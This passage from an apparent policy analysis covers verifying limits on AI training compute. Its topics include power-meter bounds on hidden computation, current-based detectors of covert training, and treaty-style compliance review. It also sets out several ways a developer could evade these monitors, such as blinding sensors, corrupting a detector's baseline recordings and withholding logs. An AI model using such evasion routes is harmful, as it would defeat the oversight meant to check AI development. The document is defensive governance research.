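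Re-running a sample of the declared job can narrow the range. If the job ran at 40 per cent on all the chips, it occupied them for about 23 days. B can then ask what the chips did for the other seven days. If A says they were idle, B would want to check that with an electricity meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy Nvidia's A100 chip needed for one operation varied about 25-fold with the data and the number format (how many digits the chip uses for each number). It varied twofold even within one common format. The same meter reading could therefore reflect many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones.

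They calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could not rule out, as a share of the most the chip could do in the declared format. If B also knows the format of the declared work, that amount is 116 per cent, which is above 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. The figure falls to 34 per cent if B can re-run the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, and to 5.9 per cent if B can also make favourable assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power.

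These are worst cases, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues hid in an experiment was 41 per cent. But nobody has a dependable way to verify the clock speed from outside, so even the 34 per cent figure is not yet achievable. In the example, 34 per cent of full capacity would be 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the run that A declared. This is only a rough estimate, because it scales up measurements from single chips.

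### What kind of work were the chips doing?

B may not need to count every operation if it can tell training from other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' questions, and raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings.

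A detector that learned what permitted work looks like caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and other work. Kimpson reports that they were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary cases, but that one detected only 43 per cent of training under a disguise that was not in its examples. The newer approach therefore seems better, since B does not have to predict how A might cheat.

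The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips, each with its own probe, would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so B would have to combine the signals from many chips before investigating. The test also used a small model, with 168 million parameters.

The recordings of permitted work are a more worrying weakness. If A secretly trains a model while B is recording, the detector may later miss hidden training. If the recordings are only incomplete, the detector usually raises so many false alarms that B notices. B can run some known training to confirm that the detector still responds, but this test failed to expose one kind of corruption that Kimpson tried. B would have to supervise the recordings closely, which requires temporary access to A's chips.

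### How ready are these methods?

Three long reports surveyed the field before the 2026 tests. They broadly agree on the methods but differ in how soon they expect them to work:

| | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation; technical layers need much more research | Secured computers check models, data and code; covers only work on thousands of chips for months | Chip registers, satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence |
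| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors could start at once; most other methods need years of research | Physical access can replace missing technology; some methods need no access to code | Track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort | Parties inspect and monitor the hardware; only test results leave the neutral data centre | Satellites and intelligence limit what a state can leave out |

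The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe are security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each could provide separate evidence, so A would have to defeat all of them at once.

Researchers disagree most about devices that B could add to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of them after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one promising type. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. The 2026 results fit this more cautious view better. Kimpson got a sensor working on one chip but also found ways to blind it, and the traffic recorder exists only in simulation.

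Even a perfect device covers only the chips it is attached to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, including these three reports, and found that they focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The data centre in the example is about that size and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months.

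Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large, visible sites. The narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track than old ones. Shavit warned in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. These chips matter less as newer ones become faster, but each becomes more useful for training a model in secret as training methods become more efficient.

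## Who decides whether a commitment was kept, and what if the data are missing?

A power meter or a cryptographic proof can establish what A's chips did, but someone still has to decide whether A kept its promise. That decision is hardest when A's report is late, incomplete or missing. Reviewers probably face this problem more often than proven fraud.

### From declaration to remedy

Suppose A's declaration for the first quarter is due on 30 April. The reviewer first checks that it has arrived and is complete, but not yet whether the figures are true. In May the reviewer sends questions, such as about 5 million chip-hours that appear in no job log. A replies in June. The reviewer then issues a finding and, if necessary, a remedy, such as extra inspections. Once a year the parties consider whether the indicator still works, and revise it if it doesn't.

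Without the check on receipt, A could submit an incomplete form on time and use up the review period while the reviewer asks for the missing data. Any revision of the definitions has to wait until the finding is issued, because otherwise A could respond to a difficult question by proposing a new definition.

The reviewer also needs a third possible finding, "insufficient evidence", besides "kept" and "broken". Without it, the reviewer has to treat missing data as evidence that the commitment was either kept or broken.

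### Help, advice or an equal vote

Governments have used very different kinds of reviewers. The table compares the reviewers under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change with the joint commissions set up under US arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement | Joint commission |
|---|---|---|---|
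| Who reviews | A committee of ten governments; all the parties take the final decision | Teams of experts, and a separate committee of 12 members | Officials from both sides |
| What they may ask for | Further information; a visit if the country invites one | Explanations of what the country reported | Anything, but each side chooses what to provide |
| What they may conclude | That a country is not complying | How a report could improve; that a required report is missing | Only what both sides accept |
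| What can follow | Aid, a warning or the loss of some treaty rights | Advice, help in finding support, a suggested action plan | Whatever both sides agree |

Under the Montreal procedure, another country, the treaty's secretariat or the country in trouble can raise a case. A country that reports itself explains why it cannot comply despite its best efforts, and the committee works out a plan with it. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline for ending production of CFCs. They backed international aid for closing its factories, on condition that Russia limited its exports and resolved any problems with its reports before the money was paid out. Russia objected to the terms, but the country under review has no part in the committee's recommendation, and the other parties adopted them. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000, about five years late.

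The parties treat a missing report as a violation. Their decisions name each country that has failed to report and declare it in non-compliance until it submits the data. Many developing countries reported late or not at all in the early 1990s, and the treaty's fund then paid for national offices to collect the figures. Nearly all of the 198 parties now report every year, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to the public naming and how much to the money. The procedure is much less effective when a report is complete but wrong, and the new CFC-11 emissions were discovered only through atmospheric measurements.

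Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have to be "facilitative" and "non-punitive". Expert teams check whether a country's report follows the guidelines, but they cannot judge whether its climate target is ambitious enough. The country can comment on their draft. A 12-member committee can take up a missing report on its own initiative and state publicly that it is missing, but it needs the country's consent to consider significant and persistent inconsistencies in a submitted report. A government is therefore safer submitting a poor report than none. That may be a reasonable way to start, because experts can help improve a poor report. Even so, fewer than half of the parties met the first deadline for the current reports, at the end of 2024, though the poorest countries and small island states could choose when to report.

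A joint commission gives the accused an equal voice, which works well when both sides want a solution. In 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged in such a commission that it had not dismantled 41 old missile launchers on time. It promised to finish by 1 June and to keep new missile submarines from starting sea trials until then, and it did both. But in 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Neither side could outvote the other, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. One side can also stay away. Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission in November 2022, and the commission did not meet again before the treaty expired.

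A joint commission would suit A and B for settling what counts as a training run, since they know best what they meant, but not for deciding whether A broke the limit, because A could block the finding. The Montreal procedure's offer of help fits AI developers less well than it fitted poor countries, because a frontier developer that says it cannot keep proper logs has usually not spent the money to do so.

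### Deciding on the facts available

International trade law has a more demanding rule for missing data. A company *dumps* a product by selling it abroad for less than at home. Producers in the importing country can ask their government to investigate and impose a duty, but only the exporter knows its home prices. Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement therefore lets the investigating authority base its decision on the "facts available" if a party refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation.

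Suppose a steelmaker exports at $500 a tonne, and its accusers say it charges $650 at home. If the steelmaker doesn't respond, the authority may use the $650 figure and calculate a dumping margin of 30 per cent. If the true home price is $550, responding would have reduced the margin to 10 per cent.

An annex to the agreement keeps this from becoming a punishment. The authority must tell the exporter in advance exactly what information it needs and what will happen if the exporter does not provide it. It must use imperfect data if the exporter acted to the best of its ability, and it should check the accusers' figures against independent sources such as price lists and customs records. Under the annex, a party that withholds information may still get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated.

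In 2001, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished between a company that cannot supply data and one that refuses to. The United States had drawn an adverse conclusion about Kawasaki Steel, a Japanese company that failed to provide the prices charged by an affiliate in California. The affiliate, one of the companies that had requested the investigation, had refused to give Kawasaki the prices. The Appellate Body ruled that the United States had no good grounds for calling Kawasaki uncooperative.

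### Should silence count against A?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why silence can be revealing. Suppose the largest runs of four companies used 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each company wants to appear as low as possible. If B assumes that any silent company is at the average of 1.0, the companies at 0.7 and 0.9 will publish their logs. The other two average 1.2, so the company at 1.1 will publish as well. Only the company at 1.3 stays silent, and B can infer that its run was the largest. Counting missing data in A's favour would also make losing the logs A's best response to a bad quarter.

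This reasoning holds only if companies can disclose their data without any drawback, and often they can't. Silence is weak evidence of a broken promise when honest companies also have good reasons for it, as with the zeros in the White House scores. Suppose 20 of 100 companies broke their promise, and 18 of those withhold their logs. If half of the 80 honest companies also withhold theirs, only 18 of the 58 silent companies, or 31 per cent, broke their promise.

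B can change those odds by having an auditor both sides accept read the logs in confidence. If only 2 per cent of honest companies still refuse, about 92 per cent of the silent ones are violators. An agreement should therefore offer a confidential way to comply before it attaches consequences to silence. It is also fairer to punish A for failing to report, which nobody can dispute, than to declare that A broke the limit. But the penalty has to be substantial, or a company that did break the limit will simply accept the penalty for not reporting.

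When logs are missing, someone still has to estimate how much computation they would have recorded. Suppose A's largest declared run used 0.90 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and A has no logs for 5 million chip-hours. At the chips' maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, those hours could have added 0.18 × 10²⁶ FLOP and taken the run over the limit. At A's usual 40 per cent of full speed, they would have added 0.07 × 10²⁶ and kept the run below it. The finding depends on which speed is assumed, so the parties should agree on the assumption before any logs go missing. A sensible rule would use the lower figure for a company that reported the loss itself and offered other evidence, and the higher figure for a company that refused to answer.

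### Who would judge the AI developers?

Under the White House accord of September 2026, a committee of each company's own directors reviews compliance. If the company gave its auditor nothing, those directors would decide how to interpret that. President Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But an overseer would have little to enforce, because the accord only suggests what companies "should" do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

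Three proposals in Congress would move the decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | Who examines the developer | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
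| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, judged against the government's own standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before release, so a developer that submits nothing gets no approval, and nobody has to infer that it did anything wrong. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 works similarly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request before they could deploy a model. Requiring approval before release would not let a regulator check a model that the company keeps for its own research. The SAFE AI Act covers this case because its evaluators would also test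 models before internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI would then need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack many of the routine reports needed to know when to do so. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Secretary could use the emergency power only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That danger would be difficult to show if the company had withheld the evidence.

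Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan in July, and Trahan outlined a revision in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revision's text was still unpublished a week later. Under the July version, a licensed outside verifier judges whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and an outside auditor hired by the company certifies that the company follows it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also lists penalties of up to US$1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting rules.

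The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives verifiers a reason to insist on seeing important records. A verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Reviewers can also miss deadlines. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a developer could exploit it by withholding files until the deadline passed. The review period should therefore begin only when the developer has submitted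 a complete file.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted, but a federal judge would make the final decision, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A judge is a useful safeguard against careless or political accusations, though a court may take days to rule, which is too long in an emergency. Current federal practice shows why companies might want that safeguard. Under an executive order of June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency examines models before release, and the White House is keeping the group's framework secret. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a real review process needs published thresholds and fixed timelines, though the government can still keep its test methods classified. If developers don't know what the reviewers require,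 they can't tell whether the information they have submitted is complete.

### Replacing a worn-out indicator

The July FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an official would review that threshold at least every two years. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. This is fair to companies because they can't be found in breach of a rule that didn't exist when they acted. But the official could only raise the threshold, even though the bill requires the official to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows changes in either direction, but each requires a joint resolution of Congress, and passing one could easily take longer than the technology takes to change.

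The FRONTIER Act is better at replacing outdated tests than outdated thresholds. Applicants for a verifier's licence must explain how their benchmarks and methods will keep up with the technology, and a licensed verifier loses its licence if its benchmarks or methods become obsolete.

### A model clause

A and B could write these lessons into their own agreement. In the clause below, the reviewer is a panel that both companies fund and neither controls. The time periods are only examples.

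1. Each company sends the panel its declaration within 30 days of the end of a quarter. Within 7 days, the panel confirms that the declaration is complete or lists what is missing. The company then has 30 days to fill the gaps. Showing confidential records to the agreed auditor counts as providing them.
2. Once the declaration is complete or those 30 days have passed, the panel has 21 days to ask questions and the company has 21 days to reply. Within a further 30 days, the panel finds that the company kept the limit, broke it, or that the evidence is insufficient. If the panel misses its deadline, the matter stays open and neither company may treat the delay as a finding.
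3. If records are still missing, the panel adds the unexplained chip-hours to the company's largest run. It counts them at the company's usual rate of use if the company reported the gap itself, explained it and offered other evidence. Otherwise it counts them at the chips' maximum speed. The company may correct the result later with better evidence.
4. A declaration that remains incomplete is a breach of the duty to report, whatever the panel finds about the limit. Until the company completes it, the company may not start a training run above a tenth of the limit.
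5. If the companies dispute a measurement, a laboratory that they named in advance repeats it. The middle one of the three figures counts, so neither company gains by exaggerating and a single bad reading from the laboratory cannot decide the case.
6. The panel reviews the limit every year. It also does so whenever a model trained with a tenth of the permitted computation matches the best model that existed when the companies set the limit. It may propose a higher limit, a lower one or a different indicator. If the companies do not agree on a replacement within 90 days, they adopt the panel's proposal. They report under both the old and the new rule for two quarters, and the old rule binds them until the new one takes over. No change affects a run that has already begun.
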